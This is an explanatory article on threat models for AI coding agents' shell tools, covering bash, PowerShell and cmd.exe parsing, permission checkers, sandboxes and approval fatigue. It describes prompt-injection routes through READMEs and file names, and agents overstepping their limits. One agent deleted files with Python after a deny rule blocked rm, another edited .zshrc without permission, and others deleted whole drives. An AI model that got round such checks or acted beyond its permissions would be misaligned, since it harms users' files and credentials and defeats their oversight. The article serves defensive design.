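# Threat models for AI agents' command-shell tools on Windows and Unix

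## How an agent runs shell commands, and how Windows and Unix shells differ

A shell is a program that reads commands as text and carries them out, mostly by starting other programs. On Linux and macOS, both in the Unix family, the usual shells are bash and close relatives such as zsh. Windows has PowerShell and the older cmd.exe. An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. Agents that write code or operate computers do much of their work through a shell, because a single command line can search a code base or run its tests, and developers don't have to build a special tool for each job.

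A tool that can run any command is risky because it can delete whatever its user can delete and send away whatever its user can read. A threat model for such a tool sets out what it could harm, who might cause that harm and which defence has to stop it. Windows and Unix shells parse and execute commands differently, so a defence that depends on how bash works may fail in PowerShell.

### From the model to a running process

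Suppose a user asks an agent which files in a project have changed since yesterday. The model has no access to the disk and can only produce text, so it writes a request to use a tool, with a command inside:

```bash
find "$HOME/project" -type f -mtime -1
```

The command uses `find` to search for regular files under the project folder that changed less than a day ago. The model sends its request to the harness, an ordinary program that carries out the model's actions and enforces the user's permissions. The harness's shell tool runs command strings in a shell.

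Before a command runs, a command checker inspects the command string and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. For example, the Bash tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, generally needs permission but runs a built-in set of read-only commands without asking, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*. Users can add their own rules, and in "auto mode" a classifier decides most of the cases that would otherwise go to the user.

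If the checker allows the command, the harness starts a shell and passes it the command string. The shell interprets the string and starts `find`, which searches the folder and prints a list of paths. The harness adds that output to the conversation. The model then generates its next action, which may be another command or an answer to the user.

Claude Code starts a separate process for each bash command, so little carries over between commands. An environment variable that one command sets is gone when the next one starts. A change of working directory does carry over, but only inside the project or other directories the user has added. The user's aliases and shell functions apply throughout, because the harness reads the shell's startup file when the session begins. The same command text can therefore do different things on two developers' machines, and a checker that examines only the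 text cannot detect the difference.

The operating system decides what the command may access based on the identity of the process running it. On Unix, a new process normally inherits the user identity of the process that started it. Windows works in much the same way. Microsoft's *CreateProcessA function (processthreadsapi.h)* describes the new process as running in the security context of its caller. When a developer starts the harness, it therefore runs with the developer's rights, as do the shell and `find`. Unless the designer adds a sandbox (limits on file and network access that the operating system enforces on a process and its descendants), the system treats a deletion that the model proposed the same as one that the developer typed.

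The model can propose a harmful command by mistake or because of prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a file, web page or tool output and the model treats them as its user's. Prompt injection is possible because the user's request and the output of tools reach the model as one stream of text, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts carry the user's authority. Even a file listing can contain injected instructions, because a file name can be a whole sentence and `find` prints it like any other name. Whether the cause is a mistake or an injection, the checker receives a command string and cannot assume that the command is safe.

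### How bash turns text into a list of arguments

Bash begins by cutting the line into tokens, meaning words and operators such as `|` and `;`. It then rewrites the words in a fixed order, which GNU's *3.5 Shell Expansions*, a chapter of the bash manual, lays out:

1. Brace expansion turns `{a,b}.txt` into `a.txt` and `b.txt`.
2. Working from left to right, bash replaces `~` with the home directory and variables with their values, does any arithmetic, and performs command substitution, which runs an inner command and puts its output in its place.
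3. Word splitting breaks up unquoted results of the previous step, by default at spaces, tabs and newlines.
4. Filename expansion replaces a pattern such as `*.txt` with the names of matching files.
5. Quote removal deletes the quotation marks that the author of the command typed.

Only brace expansion, word splitting and filename expansion can turn one word into several, apart from a few special forms that stand for whole lists. If a variable `f` holds the name `my notes.txt`, `cat $f` gives `cat` two arguments, `my` and `notes.txt`, while `cat "$f"` gives it one. The number of arguments in `cat *.txt` is even harder to predict, because it depends on how many files in the directory match when the command runs.

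If the user's home is `/home/ana`, the `find` command above becomes a list of six strings: `find`, `/home/ana/project`, `-type`, `f`, `-mtime` and `-1`. Bash looks up the first as the name of a program and passes the whole list to the operating system. zzz.buzz's *Argv and Command Line Parsing on Linux and Windows* (2018) explains that `execve`, the Unix call that starts a program, takes an array with one string for each argument. Nothing between the shell and the program has to parse the text again, so an argument that contains a space stays in one piece.

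A checker works on a command's text before the shell expands it. It can recognise `find`, but it has only the name of a variable whose value `find` will receive, and it can't learn the output of a command substitution without running the inner command. A cautious program may give up on even simple syntax. For example, when a command overruns its time limit, Claude Code normally moves it into the background, but it stops a compound command that it can't fully parse into simple ones. Anthropic lists expansions as ordinary as `${VAR}` among the things the harness can't parse.

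### How PowerShell differs

PowerShell also splits its input into tokens, but it then interprets them in one of two modes. In expression mode, as Microsoft's *about_Parsing* shows, `2+2` is arithmetic and gives the number 4. In argument mode, which begins after a command name, `Write-Output 2+2` prints the string "2+2". Parentheses switch back to expression mode, so `Write-Output (2+2)` prints 4. They can also hold an entire command, so a PowerShell argument may itself be a small program.

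PowerShell's parser produces a syntax tree, which shows the parts of a command and how they nest. Microsoft makes this parser available to other programs. Microsoft's *System.Management.Automation.Language Namespace* lists the kinds of node in the tree, including separate ones for a command, a pipeline, a block of code in braces and a method call. Microsoft (2012), a blog post on checking scripts, uses the tree to find every command in a file and look each one up among the known aliases, without running the script. Bash has no comparable public interface, so checkers for it usually depend on separately written parsers, which may parse unusual commands differently from bash. This gives PowerShell checkers an advantage, but the tree doesn't resolve every ambiguity. In `dir -Path a*`, for example, the parser cannot determine before the command runs whether `a*` is the value of `-Path` or a separate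 argument.

Most of PowerShell's own commands are cmdlets. Microsoft's *Cmdlet Overview* defines these as instances of classes in .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, and contrasts them with stand-alone executables. For example, `Get-ChildItem`, which lists files, is .NET code that runs inside the PowerShell process. On Linux, administrators put `sudo` in front of a command to run it with higher privileges. Microsoft's *PowerShell differences on non-Windows platforms* says this fails with a cmdlet because PowerShell runs most commands in memory, so the administrator has to start a new PowerShell process under `sudo`. Security software that watches for new processes can't detect a cmdlet this way either, because running a cmdlet doesn't create a process.

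Cmdlets also pass objects through the `|` operator, whereas programs in bash pass a stream of bytes, usually lines of text. For example, `Get-ChildItem` outputs one object for each file, with properties such as `Length` and `LastWriteTime`, and the next cmdlet reads the property it needs instead of extracting it from text. Objects also have methods. The expression `(Get-Date).AddDays(-1)` gets yesterday's date by subtracting a day from the current date with a .NET method rather than a cmdlet. The same notation gives access to much more of .NET than its date functions.

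PowerShell resolves command names more loosely than bash does. According to Microsoft, it searches for a bare name first among aliases, then functions, cmdlets and external programs. Many aliases are built in. On Windows, Microsoft's *about_Aliases* lists `ls` and `dir` as aliases for `Get-ChildItem`, and `rm` as an alias for `Remove-Item`. Microsoft also documents that aliases, cmdlets and parameter names are case-insensitive on every operating system, although external programs follow the rules of the file system. If PowerShell finds no exact match, it tries the name again with `Get-` in front, so `service` runs `Get-Service`. An alias can also hide a cmdlet. In an example from Microsoft's page on the search order, a user defines `Get-Date` as an alias for `Get-ChildItem`, after which `Get-Date` lists files. A checker that compares names as plain strings will miss most of these cases.

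### Command lines on Windows, and cmd.exe

When PowerShell starts an ordinary program such as `git`, the difference from Unix comes from the operating system. Windows gives a new process a single command-line string. The program that starts the process joins the arguments into that string, and the new process splits them apart. Microsoft's *Everyone quotes command line arguments the wrong way* notes that each program may split the string in its own way, though most follow the convention of Microsoft's C library. The article's first example uses a standard library function that joins arguments with spaces and adds no quotation marks. The caller passes two arguments, `argument 1` and `argument 2`, but the child process receives four, so a checker that approved the caller's two arguments would not have checked the ones the child process received.

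PowerShell joins the arguments itself, and Microsoft changed the method in version 7.3. The older method can lose quotation marks inside an argument and drop empty arguments, while the newer one keeps both. On Windows, version 7.3 and later still use the old method for cmd.exe, batch files and several types of script. The token `--%` turns off PowerShell's own parsing for the rest of the line. PowerShell then fills in only environment variables written in the Windows style, such as `%USERPROFILE%`, and passes everything else to the program unchanged.

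The oldest of the shells, cmd.exe, works on whole lines of text. It substitutes `%`-style variables before it looks for operators such as `&` and `|`, so an ampersand in a variable's value can split a command in two. It also sets up redirections, and it passes on the remaining text without forming a list of arguments. Bash looks for operators before it substitutes variables, so a semicolon in a variable's value stays an ordinary character.

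The C library and cmd.exe also interpret quotation marks differently. Under the C library's convention, a backslash before a quotation mark makes the mark part of the argument. But cmd.exe does not treat the backslash as an escape character, so the quotation mark ends the quoted text, and an operator that the caller believed was safely inside quotes takes effect. Microsoft recommends first quoting every argument for the program that will receive it and then, only if cmd.exe will handle the line, putting a `^` before each character that cmd.exe treats as special.

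A tool that never calls cmd.exe directly can still invoke it, because Windows uses cmd.exe to run batch files. The documentation for the Azure command-line program `az` describes a case with no attacker in *quoting-issues-with-powershell.md*. A PowerShell user passes `az` a web address that contains an `&` and is correctly single-quoted. The address has no spaces, so PowerShell passes it on without quotes. Then cmd.exe, which runs `az`, splits the address at the `&` and tries to run the second half as a command.

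### Shells that run on the other system

PowerShell can also run on Unix, and bash on Windows. Windows users have two common ways to get bash. Git Bash comes with Git for Windows, the Windows edition of the version-control program, and consists of bash and a set of Unix tools compiled as Windows programs. It accepts bash commands, but the files, permissions and processes are still those of Windows. Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL) runs a Linux system on the Windows machine. Its current version, WSL2, uses a real Linux kernel in a light virtual machine. It is only partly separated from Windows, because Windows drives normally appear inside it under paths such as `/mnt/c`, and Linux commands can change files there.

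PowerShell also runs on Linux and macOS. Microsoft removed `ls`, `rm`, `cat` and other aliases from those versions because they would hide the native programs of the same name. According to Microsoft, PowerShell on these systems does not enforce execution policy, the setting that controls which script files may run.

| Shell | System beneath it | What `ls` normally runs | How a separate program gets its arguments |
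|---|---|---|---|
| bash on Linux or macOS | Unix | the program `ls` | as a list |
| bash in WSL2 | Linux, inside Windows | the program `ls` | as a list |
| Git Bash | Windows | a Windows build of `ls` | as one string, for ordinary Windows programs |
| PowerShell on Windows | Windows | the cmdlet `Get-ChildItem` | as one string |
| PowerShell 7 on Linux or macOS | Unix | the program `ls` | as a list |
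| cmd.exe | Windows | nothing, unless somebody has installed an `ls` | as one string |

PowerShell on Windows can mean either of two products, which Microsoft's *What is Windows PowerShell?* describes as separate. Windows PowerShell 5.1 ships with the operating system, runs on the old .NET Framework and gets no new features. PowerShell 7 is installed separately and runs on the newer, cross-platform .NET. According to Microsoft's *Migrating from Windows PowerShell 5.1 to PowerShell 7*, both can be installed on the same machine, as `powershell.exe` and `pwsh.exe`, with separate startup scripts and event logs. Version 7 also added to the language, including a short conditional operator that 5.1 rejects as a syntax error. A checker should therefore use the parser of the version that will run the command, and it has to find out which version that is. Claude Code looks for `pwsh.exe` and falls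 back to `powershell.exe`, so the version varies from machine to machine.

### When coding agents began to use PowerShell directly

Until the spring of 2026, Claude Code's shell on Windows was Git Bash. Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026) announced a native PowerShell tool in version 2.1.84, as a preview that users had to switch on. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the tool is now on by default for Windows users who don't have Git Bash and for most of those who do, but users on Linux, macOS and WSL still have to switch it on. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also runs commands natively on Windows, and OpenAI's *Windows* describes WSL2 as the alternative for people who need a Linux environment.

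Where both of Claude Code's shell tools are available, the model uses PowerShell as the primary shell and bash for Unix scripts. Each tool has its own permission rules, so an administrator who wrote a check for only the Bash tool has to extend it, or PowerShell commands will go uninspected. Unlike the Bash tool, the PowerShell tool doesn't load the user's startup scripts, which removes one source of unexpected aliases. It also has no sandbox on Windows, so security there depends more on the checker.

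### One task in both shells

The PowerShell counterpart of the `find` command looks like this:

```powershell
Get-ChildItem "$HOME\project" -Recurse -File |
  Where-Object { $_.LastWriteTime -gt (Get-Date).AddDays(-1) }
```

The first cmdlet produces an object for every file under the folder. The second runs the block in braces once for each object, which it calls `$_`, and lets through those with a modification time later than this moment yesterday. PowerShell turns the objects into text only at the end, for the model to read. (The two results can differ a little, since `find` includes hidden files and `Get-ChildItem` leaves them out unless the command asks for them.)

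In the bash version, a checker has to examine one command name and five words, one of which contains a variable. The structure is simple, but `find` itself is difficult to check because most of its options only select files, while a few delete them or start other programs. The checker therefore needs a list of options for `find` and another for each other program it allows.

The PowerShell version gives the checker a deeper tree. Its top level is a pipeline of two commands, `Get-ChildItem` and `Where-Object`. The second contains a block of code, the block contains a comparison, and one side of the comparison contains a third command, `Get-Date`. A checker that looks only at commands finds all three, which are harmless, but misses `AddDays` because the tree records it as a method call. In this case the method just computes a date, but the checker can't confirm that from the tree alone, because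 the tree records the method's name but not the type of object that `Get-Date` will return.

An experienced user, or a model that has learned from such users, might write the same request more briefly:

```powershell
gci $home\project -rec -file | ? { $_.lastwritetime -gt (date).adddays(-1) }
```

The tree has nearly the same shape, but none of the three command names matches the longer version. `gci` and `?` are built-in aliases, and PowerShell accepts `-rec` because it is long enough to identify `-Recurse`. `date` is neither an alias nor a cmdlet. PowerShell tries adding `Get-` to it only after looking for an external program with that name. If the Unix tools from Git for Windows are on the search path, PowerShell runs their `date` program, which returns text, so the call to `adddays` fails. To predict the result, the checker needs to know what is installed on the machine as well as the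 command's text.

A log of new processes can record the Unix `find` command with all its arguments. For the longer PowerShell version, the log has one entry, for PowerShell itself, and none for the three cmdlets or the method call.

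## Listing what can be harmed, by whom, and what must stop it

A threat model starts as a list of what is worth protecting (the assets) and what could harm it. For a shell tool, it helps to distinguish the sources of harm first, because a defence that works well against one can be useless against another.

### Mistakes, injection and hostile code

The most ordinary source of harm is an agent that, without any attacker involved, chooses the wrong command or writes the right one badly. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. In 130 of them, one cause was an action that didn't match what the user wanted, such as deleting files the user had asked the agent to archive.

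Prompt injection was a cause in only 21 reports, but public reports probably undercount it because people notice deleted files sooner than copied passwords. The cases that users didn't notice mostly involved leaked credentials, and security researchers made them public.

Hostile code can also run inside a command the agent issues, even when the model has made no mistake and nobody has misled it. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, which compiles a Rust project. If the project depends on a malicious package, that package's build script can read the user's SSH key and change the shell's configuration.

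Written instructions don't reliably prevent mistakes. In 56 of the reports the model failed to follow an instruction from the user, sometimes because the harness had dropped it while shortening a long conversation. Screening web pages and files for injected text doesn't help either, because these mistakes don't involve any. A command checker has a better chance of stopping a mistake because the damage is often visible in the command, as when a recursive deletion targets the wrong folder. But a blocked agent may look for another way to finish its task. When Codex's deny list blocked `rm`, for instance, an agent deleted the files with Python.

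An attacker who uses prompt injection can choose a command to evade the checker, such as an allowed program with an unusual option that makes it run other code, or a command that would be fine in other circumstances. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for bash on Linux that examines the command and the paths it refers to, but not the user's request or the conversation. Such a checker can recognise a command that deletes a system folder, but it can't tell whether the user wanted to upload a particular file. Liu and colleagues intend it to complement a sandbox, not replace one.

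Hostile code inside a reasonable command gets past the model's judgement, the checker and the user's approval, because all three consider only the command. The remaining defence is a sandbox, which has to limit network access as well as file access. Otherwise, as OpenAI engineer David Wiesen points out in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, malicious code could send data from the machine to the internet. Even then, a sandbox doesn't protect the files it leaves accessible. In one report collected by Zhong and colleagues, a sandbox let commands read the whole disk, and an agent printed an access token from the user's settings.

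### What a developer's machine holds

Of the 207 reports in which Zhong and colleagues found actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved something outside the project, so the list of assets has to cover the whole machine.

| Asset | Windows | Linux and macOS |
|---|---|---|
| Source code, including work not yet committed | yes | yes |
| API keys and access tokens | yes | yes |
| The harness's own permission settings | yes | yes |
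| Personal files and application data | user profile, `C:\Users\name` | home directory |
| Places that start code automatically | registry, PowerShell start-up scripts | shell start-up files, such as `.bashrc` |
| Access to other machines | domain credentials, and SSH keys if the user has them | SSH keys |
| Ways to gain another user's rights | administrator consent prompt | programs such as `sudo` |

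Source code and keys need different protection. A developer can restore deleted code if a recent copy exists in a backup or in Git. Nobody can make a leaked key secret again, so the developer has to revoke it, and prevention matters more for keys than for code.

Permission settings are easy to leave off the list of what can be harmed. In one attack on GitHub Copilot, injected text made the agent edit a settings file so that later commands ran without approval. Cursor, another coding agent, protected its settings file but compared file names case-sensitively. Windows and macOS normally ignore case in file names, so an attacker could reach the same file by changing the capitalization of its name.

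**Assets particular to Windows.** The user profile holds documents, application data and many stored credentials. Windows normally stops other users from reading it, but an agent runs as the profile's owner. According to Anthropic, Claude Code stores its own keys on Windows in a file that relies on the profile's access controls. On Linux it uses a file that only the owner can read, and on macOS it uses the system's Keychain when it can. A command that runs with the owner's rights can read either file. Links between folders also endanger the profile. Zhong and colleagues list a case in which Claude Code, while removing old working copies of a project, followed Windows directory links called junctions and permanently deleted folders in the user's profile.

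The registry is a database of settings for Windows and its applications. Users can change their own part of it without administrator rights, including entries that name programs Windows starts at every sign-in. PowerShell presents the registry as a drive, so `Remove-Item` can delete registry keys as well as files. Git keeps no copy of the registry, and a checker that examines only file paths will miss changes to it.

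Company laptops often belong to a domain, a network with centrally managed accounts. Windows automatically uses the signed-in user's domain credentials to open shared folders and internal services, so a command run as that user can open them without finding a password. Just opening a UNC path, such as `\\server\share`, can expose credentials to another machine.

**Assets particular to Unix.** A line added to a shell start-up file runs whenever the user opens a new shell. Zhong and colleagues list a case where a Cursor agent changed `.zshrc`, the start-up file for zsh, without permission. An allow rule covered `echo`, which normally just prints text, but the agent redirected its output into the file. Because Claude Code's Bash tool loads the user's start-up file, such a change could also affect Claude Code's later commands.

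SSH keys let a developer log in to servers and code-hosting services. They are usually stored in a hidden folder in the home directory. A copied key works from any machine unless a passphrase protects it.

Some Unix programs run with their owner's rights instead of those of the user who starts them. One is `sudo`, which belongs to root, the administrator account. It normally asks for a password, then accepts further commands from the same terminal for a few minutes without asking again, so an agent running in that terminal could use it to run commands as root. Access to Docker, which runs software in containers, can also be equivalent to root access. One report describes Codex running Docker commands without asking for permission.

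### The Antigravity incident

In November 2025 Google released Antigravity, a development environment built around an agent. Later that month a photographer and graphic designer reported that Antigravity had deleted everything on the D: drive of a Windows computer. The AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* (2026) dates the loss to 27 November.

The user was making a program to rate and sort photographs. According to Windows Central's *This is a critical failure on my part*, the user asked the agent to clear the program's cache before a needed server restart. The agent ran `rmdir`, a cmd.exe command that removes folders, on the root of the drive. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) adds that the user had switched on Turbo mode, in which the agent runs commands without asking. The deletion bypassed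 the Recycle Bin and attempts to recover the files failed, but the user had copies of most of them on another drive.

The cause is less certain than the loss. The agent wrote that its command had targeted the drive instead of the project folder, but a model's later explanation is weaker evidence than a log. How-To Geek's *Google Antigravity IDE deleted someone's entire drive* (2025) attributes the loss to a path-parsing error, and Zhong and colleagues classify it as a quoting problem. Google told The Register only that it was aware of the report and was investigating.

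The Cursor forum post *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive* gives better evidence of a similar loss in June 2026. The user had asked the agent to move a project folder to another drive. After moving it, the agent decided to delete the empty folder left behind. It called cmd.exe from PowerShell and put the folder's path in quotation marks inside a longer quoted string. The target became the root of C:, about 200 GB of data disappeared, and the user had to reinstall Windows. The user later recovered the command and its output from Cursor's database. The output listed many protected files from across the drive that `rmdir` had failed to delete. Cursor's staff confirmed that this kind of nested quoting can send a deletion to the wrong folder.

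Notebookcheck explains another case, in which an agent was clearing temporary Python folders and put a backslash before each inner quotation mark, as a programmer would in bash. PowerShell's escape character is the backtick, so the quotation mark ended the string early and left a stray backslash. On Windows, a backslash on its own means the root of the current drive. The agent had also added options that make `rmdir` delete everything below its target and, according to Microsoft's *Rmdir (rd)*, skip the confirmation prompt.

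Similar accidents happen on Unix. Zhong and colleagues list a case in which an agent tried to delete a file named `~` without quoting the name, so the shell expanded it and the agent deleted the user's home directory. Such errors can arise in more ways on Windows because PowerShell, cmd.exe and the program may each interpret the text in turn. PowerShell also treats square brackets in a path as a wildcard pattern, and another report attributes the loss of an F: drive to unescaped brackets.

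In the June case, Cursor's defences were poorly suited to Windows. Cursor had asked for approval when the agent deleted a single file with its built-in tool, but the `rmdir` command ran automatically. Cursor has a setting that prompts for approval before deletions, but its staff said it mainly catches `rm`, the Unix command. A checker for Windows has to recognise Windows commands and work out the path that `rmdir` will actually receive. A sandbox that allowed writes only in the project would have limited the damage even if the checker had got the path wrong.

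### Whether users read what they approve

Turbo mode removed the approval prompt in the Antigravity case, but a prompt might not have saved the files. In the June case, the agent had labelled its command as removing an empty desktop folder, and a user who trusted the label would have approved it. Many users also stop reading prompts carefully after approving many of them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

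Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

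The testers had none of their own files at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was replacing prompts with a classifier that blocked 89% of the same commands. But the fall over the session fits the idea that repetition wears attention down. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, though this is weak evidence of inattention because most commands are harmless. The stronger evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, which suggests that they do object when they have something meaningful to read.

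Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or concerning practice involving agents were more likely to often approve something without close review (70%, compared with 43% of the others). Heavy users may hear of more incidents and also approve more, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The habits were self-reported, and the sample wasn't designed to be representative.

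Many harnesses let a user answer a prompt with "don't ask again", so one hurried click can create a lasting allow rule. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. Some rules also allow much more than they appear to. Anthropic found that many users had allowed every command that starts with an interpreter such as `python`, which can run whatever code the command gives it. Zhong and colleagues list a case in which a user chose "allow always" while Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, was installing a package, and the agent then deleted the contents of the home directory.

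Windows users have faced more approval prompts, which can tire them. Wiesen recalls that Codex had no Windows sandbox in September 2025, so users there had to either approve nearly every command, even reads, or let everything run. For some of them, a bug also made Codex ignore their choice to allow a command for the session, because the command it displayed didn't match the PowerShell-wrapped version it ran.

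Confirmation prompts are more useful when they are rare. In the Cursor thread, a user suggested prompting only for destructive commands, such as recursive deletions. The staff agreed, especially for targets like the root of a drive, the home folder or anything above the project. This approach depends on a checker that can identify the target correctly.

### Running the tests of a cloned repository

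Suppose a developer asks an agent to clone an unfamiliar repository and run its tests. The agent reads the README, installs the project's dependencies, clears out an old build folder and starts the tests. The developer has ordinary user rights on a Windows laptop joined to a company domain.

| Laptop | Source of harm | Asset | Route | Layer that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | mistake | user profile and other files on the drive | a quoting error turns the build folder's path into the root of the drive | checker that works out the final path, then a sandbox that allows writes only in the project |
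| Linux | mistake | home directory | the agent deletes a stray folder named `~`, and bash expands the name | the same two layers |
| Windows | prompt injection | domain credentials | the README tells the agent to copy test data from another machine, and Windows tries to sign in there | checker that refuses network paths, then limits on the network |
| Linux | prompt injection | shell start-up file | the README presents an extra line in `.bashrc` as part of the set-up | checker that flags start-up files, then a sandbox that blocks the write |
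| Windows | hostile code | registry | a test adds an entry that starts a program at every sign-in | sandbox that covers the registry as well as files |
| Linux | hostile code | SSH keys | a test reads a private key and sends it over the network | sandbox that hides the key and blocks the network |

None of these rows relies on the user to stop the harm, because the user may approve every prompt without reading it. The table omits the repository because the developer can clone it again. After a day's work, the uncommitted changes would belong in the table. A sandbox that permits writes in the project wouldn't protect them, but frequent commits or copies that the agent can't delete would.

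The injection rows also assume that the model follows instructions planted in the README, which some models rarely would. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode, but 19% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Full Access mode. The scenarios included browser tasks worked through screenshots as well as tools that return text, so the figures may not apply exactly to a README. A shell tool that has to work with several models can't assume that they all resist injection as well as the best one does.

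The checker does little against hostile code on either laptop, because the agent runs an ordinary test command and the harmful instructions are in files the checker doesn't read. On Linux, the designer can run the tests in a sandbox. Claude Code's PowerShell tool has no sandbox on Windows, so no layer currently stops the harm in the registry row there. Anthropic recommends virtual machines for running scripts from untrusted sources. WSL2 uses one, but the developer also has to disconnect the Windows drives inside it, or the tests could still reach the user profile.

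## Checking a command before it runs

A command checker does little against hostile code inside a test suite, but it can stop a mistaken deletion. It also determines how many approval prompts the user has to read. Users stop paying attention if it asks about every command, and it protects nothing if it misreads commands and approves them. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a collection of design rules for harnesses, describes the difficulties of the permission layer as "less about rules than about reading". To avoid both excessive prompts and mistaken approvals, the checker has to interpret each command the way the shell will.

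Claude Code is a useful example because Anthropic documents how its checker matches both bash and PowerShell commands.

### Deny, ask and allow

Claude Code has three kinds of permission rule. An allow rule lets a matching command run without approval, an ask rule makes the harness ask the user first, and a deny rule blocks the command. Each rule names a tool and usually adds a pattern in parentheses, where `*` stands for any text. For example, `Bash(git log *)` covers `git log` with any arguments.

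According to Anthropic, the harness checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and the first match decides, even if a later rule is more specific. If an administrator denies `Bash(aws *)` and a developer allows `Bash(aws s3 ls)`, `aws s3 ls` stays blocked. This is inconvenient for anyone who wants a broad ban with a few exceptions, but it makes the rules easier to audit because adding an allow rule can't weaken a ban.

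When no rule matches a command, the outcome depends on the permission mode. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user unless the command is in a built-in read-only set. In auto mode, the classifier decides most of these cases. Deny and ask rules apply in both modes.

A repository can carry its own settings file, so a malicious one could include rules that approve its own commands. Claude Code applies a project's deny and ask rules immediately, because they only restrict the agent, but applies the allow rules only after the user has trusted the folder. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends the same precaution and acknowledges that people who relied on a repository's shared allow rules will see extra approval requests.

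The same work also recommends that no later layer be able to turn a refusal into an approval. Claude Code mostly follows this principle. A hook, which is a program that the harness runs at certain points, such as before each command, can't override a deny rule. A mod, which is a plugin that runs inside the harness's process, sometimes can. By default, it can't on a machine with centrally managed settings or in a session signed in through a Team or Enterprise account. Elsewhere, installing a mod means trusting it not to override the deny rules.

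### Matching a bash command

Bash rules are text patterns, so even a space can change which programs a rule matches. `Bash(ls *)` matches `ls` and `ls -la`, but `Bash(ls*)` also matches `lsof`, a different program. `Bash(git * main)` is much broader than it looks, because its `*` can stand for any git subcommand and any options before it, including an option that makes git run another program. Claude Code warns at startup about allow rules of this kind.

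One line can contain several commands, so the harness splits the line at `&&`, `||`, `;`, `|`, `|&`, `&` and newlines before matching. The line runs without a prompt only if every part is allowed or read-only. A deny or ask rule applies if any part matches it, even inside a loop or a command substitution. An ask rule for `git clean`, which deletes files that Git doesn't track, therefore covers both `cd /tmp && git clean -f` and `echo "$(git clean -f)"`. If the user chooses "don't ask again" for `git status && npm test`, Claude Code saves a rule only for `npm test`, because `git status` didn't need approval.

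The harness also removes certain wrappers, which are commands that run another command. `timeout 30 npm test` runs the tests with a time limit, and a rule for `npm test` should cover it. Claude Code's fixed list of wrappers to remove contains `timeout`, `time`, `nice`, `nohup` and a few others. It doesn't include `npx`, `docker exec` or `devbox run`, which start commands inside a development environment. An allow rule for `Bash(devbox run *)` therefore permits any command in that environment, including a recursive deletion. Anthropic recommends a separate rule for each inner command, such as `Bash(devbox run npm test)`.

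Bash also lets a command begin with a variable assignment, as in `NODE_ENV=test npm test`. Because an assignment can change what a program does, an allow rule ignores only assignments to variables that Anthropic considers safe. A deny rule ignores any assignment. In general, a checker should interpret permissions narrowly and bans broadly.

The read-only set includes `ls`, `cat`, `grep`, `find`, `diff` and read-only forms of `git`. Users can't edit the set, but they can add an ask or deny rule for any command in it. The harness also examines a command's options, so a `find` command that deletes files or runs other programs still needs approval in Manual mode, even if the user has a general allow rule for `find`.

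Claude Code checks a command before bash expands its wildcards. In `find`, `sort`, `sed` or `git`, a file name matched by an unquoted wildcard could act as an option such as `-delete`, so Claude Code asks for permission first. It runs `ls *.ts` without asking because every option of `ls` is read-only. Two harmless commands can also be risky together. Claude Code asks when a line changes to another directory and then runs `git` there, because git can run programs called hooks that the repository supplies (these are separate from the harness's hooks).

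Redirections need their own check. In the Cursor case described earlier, a rule that allowed `echo` also let the agent change the user's `.zshrc`, because nothing checked where the output went. Claude Code applies the user's file rules to the target of `>`, as if the agent were editing that file directly. The rule `Bash(git commit *)` therefore allows the command but does not by itself allow the agent to redirect its output to a file. Claude Code applies the same check to files that `tee` writes.

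If Claude Code can't fully parse a command, it prompts the user for approval. Anthropic says that an allow rule for part of the command doesn't skip this prompt in Manual mode, although sandboxed commands can run without it. Claude Code always prompts for commands longer than 10,000 characters, because they exceed the length the harness analyses. The parser's limitations therefore cause some extra prompts, but a parsing failure alone never allows a command to run.

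### Matching a PowerShell command

PowerShell rules look the same apart from the tool's name, as in `PowerShell(Get-ChildItem *)`, but the harness prepares the command differently. It gets a syntax tree from a PowerShell parse and checks each command in the tree. The tree records where each command begins and ends, so the harness doesn't have to search the text for separators.

Windows PowerShell 5.1 and PowerShell 7 both accept `|` and `;` between commands, but only PowerShell 7 and later accept `&&` and `||`. Version 5.1 rejects a line that contains them. A model that has seen a lot of bash will often write `&&`, and on a machine with only 5.1 it usually gets a syntax error and tries again. The risk is greater when a checker parses PowerShell as if it were another version, or as if it were bash, because it may split a line into different commands from the ones that will run. For example,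 `&` in bash ends a command and runs it in the background, while in PowerShell it usually runs the command named after it.

Before comparing a command's name with a rule, Claude Code replaces common aliases with the cmdlet's name, so `PowerShell(Get-ChildItem *)` also covers `gci`, `ls` and `dir`. The comparison ignores case, as PowerShell does. Without these two steps, an administrator would need a rule for each alias, and even those rules would not match if the model wrote `get-childitem`.

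Anthropic promises alias replacement only for common aliases, and a command can define new ones. The correct replacements also depend on the operating system. A checker should translate `ls` on Windows, but if it did so on Linux or macOS, it would apply one command's rule to a different command. This hardly matters for listing files, but with an allow rule for a more powerful cmdlet, the same mistake could approve a program that the rule's author never considered.

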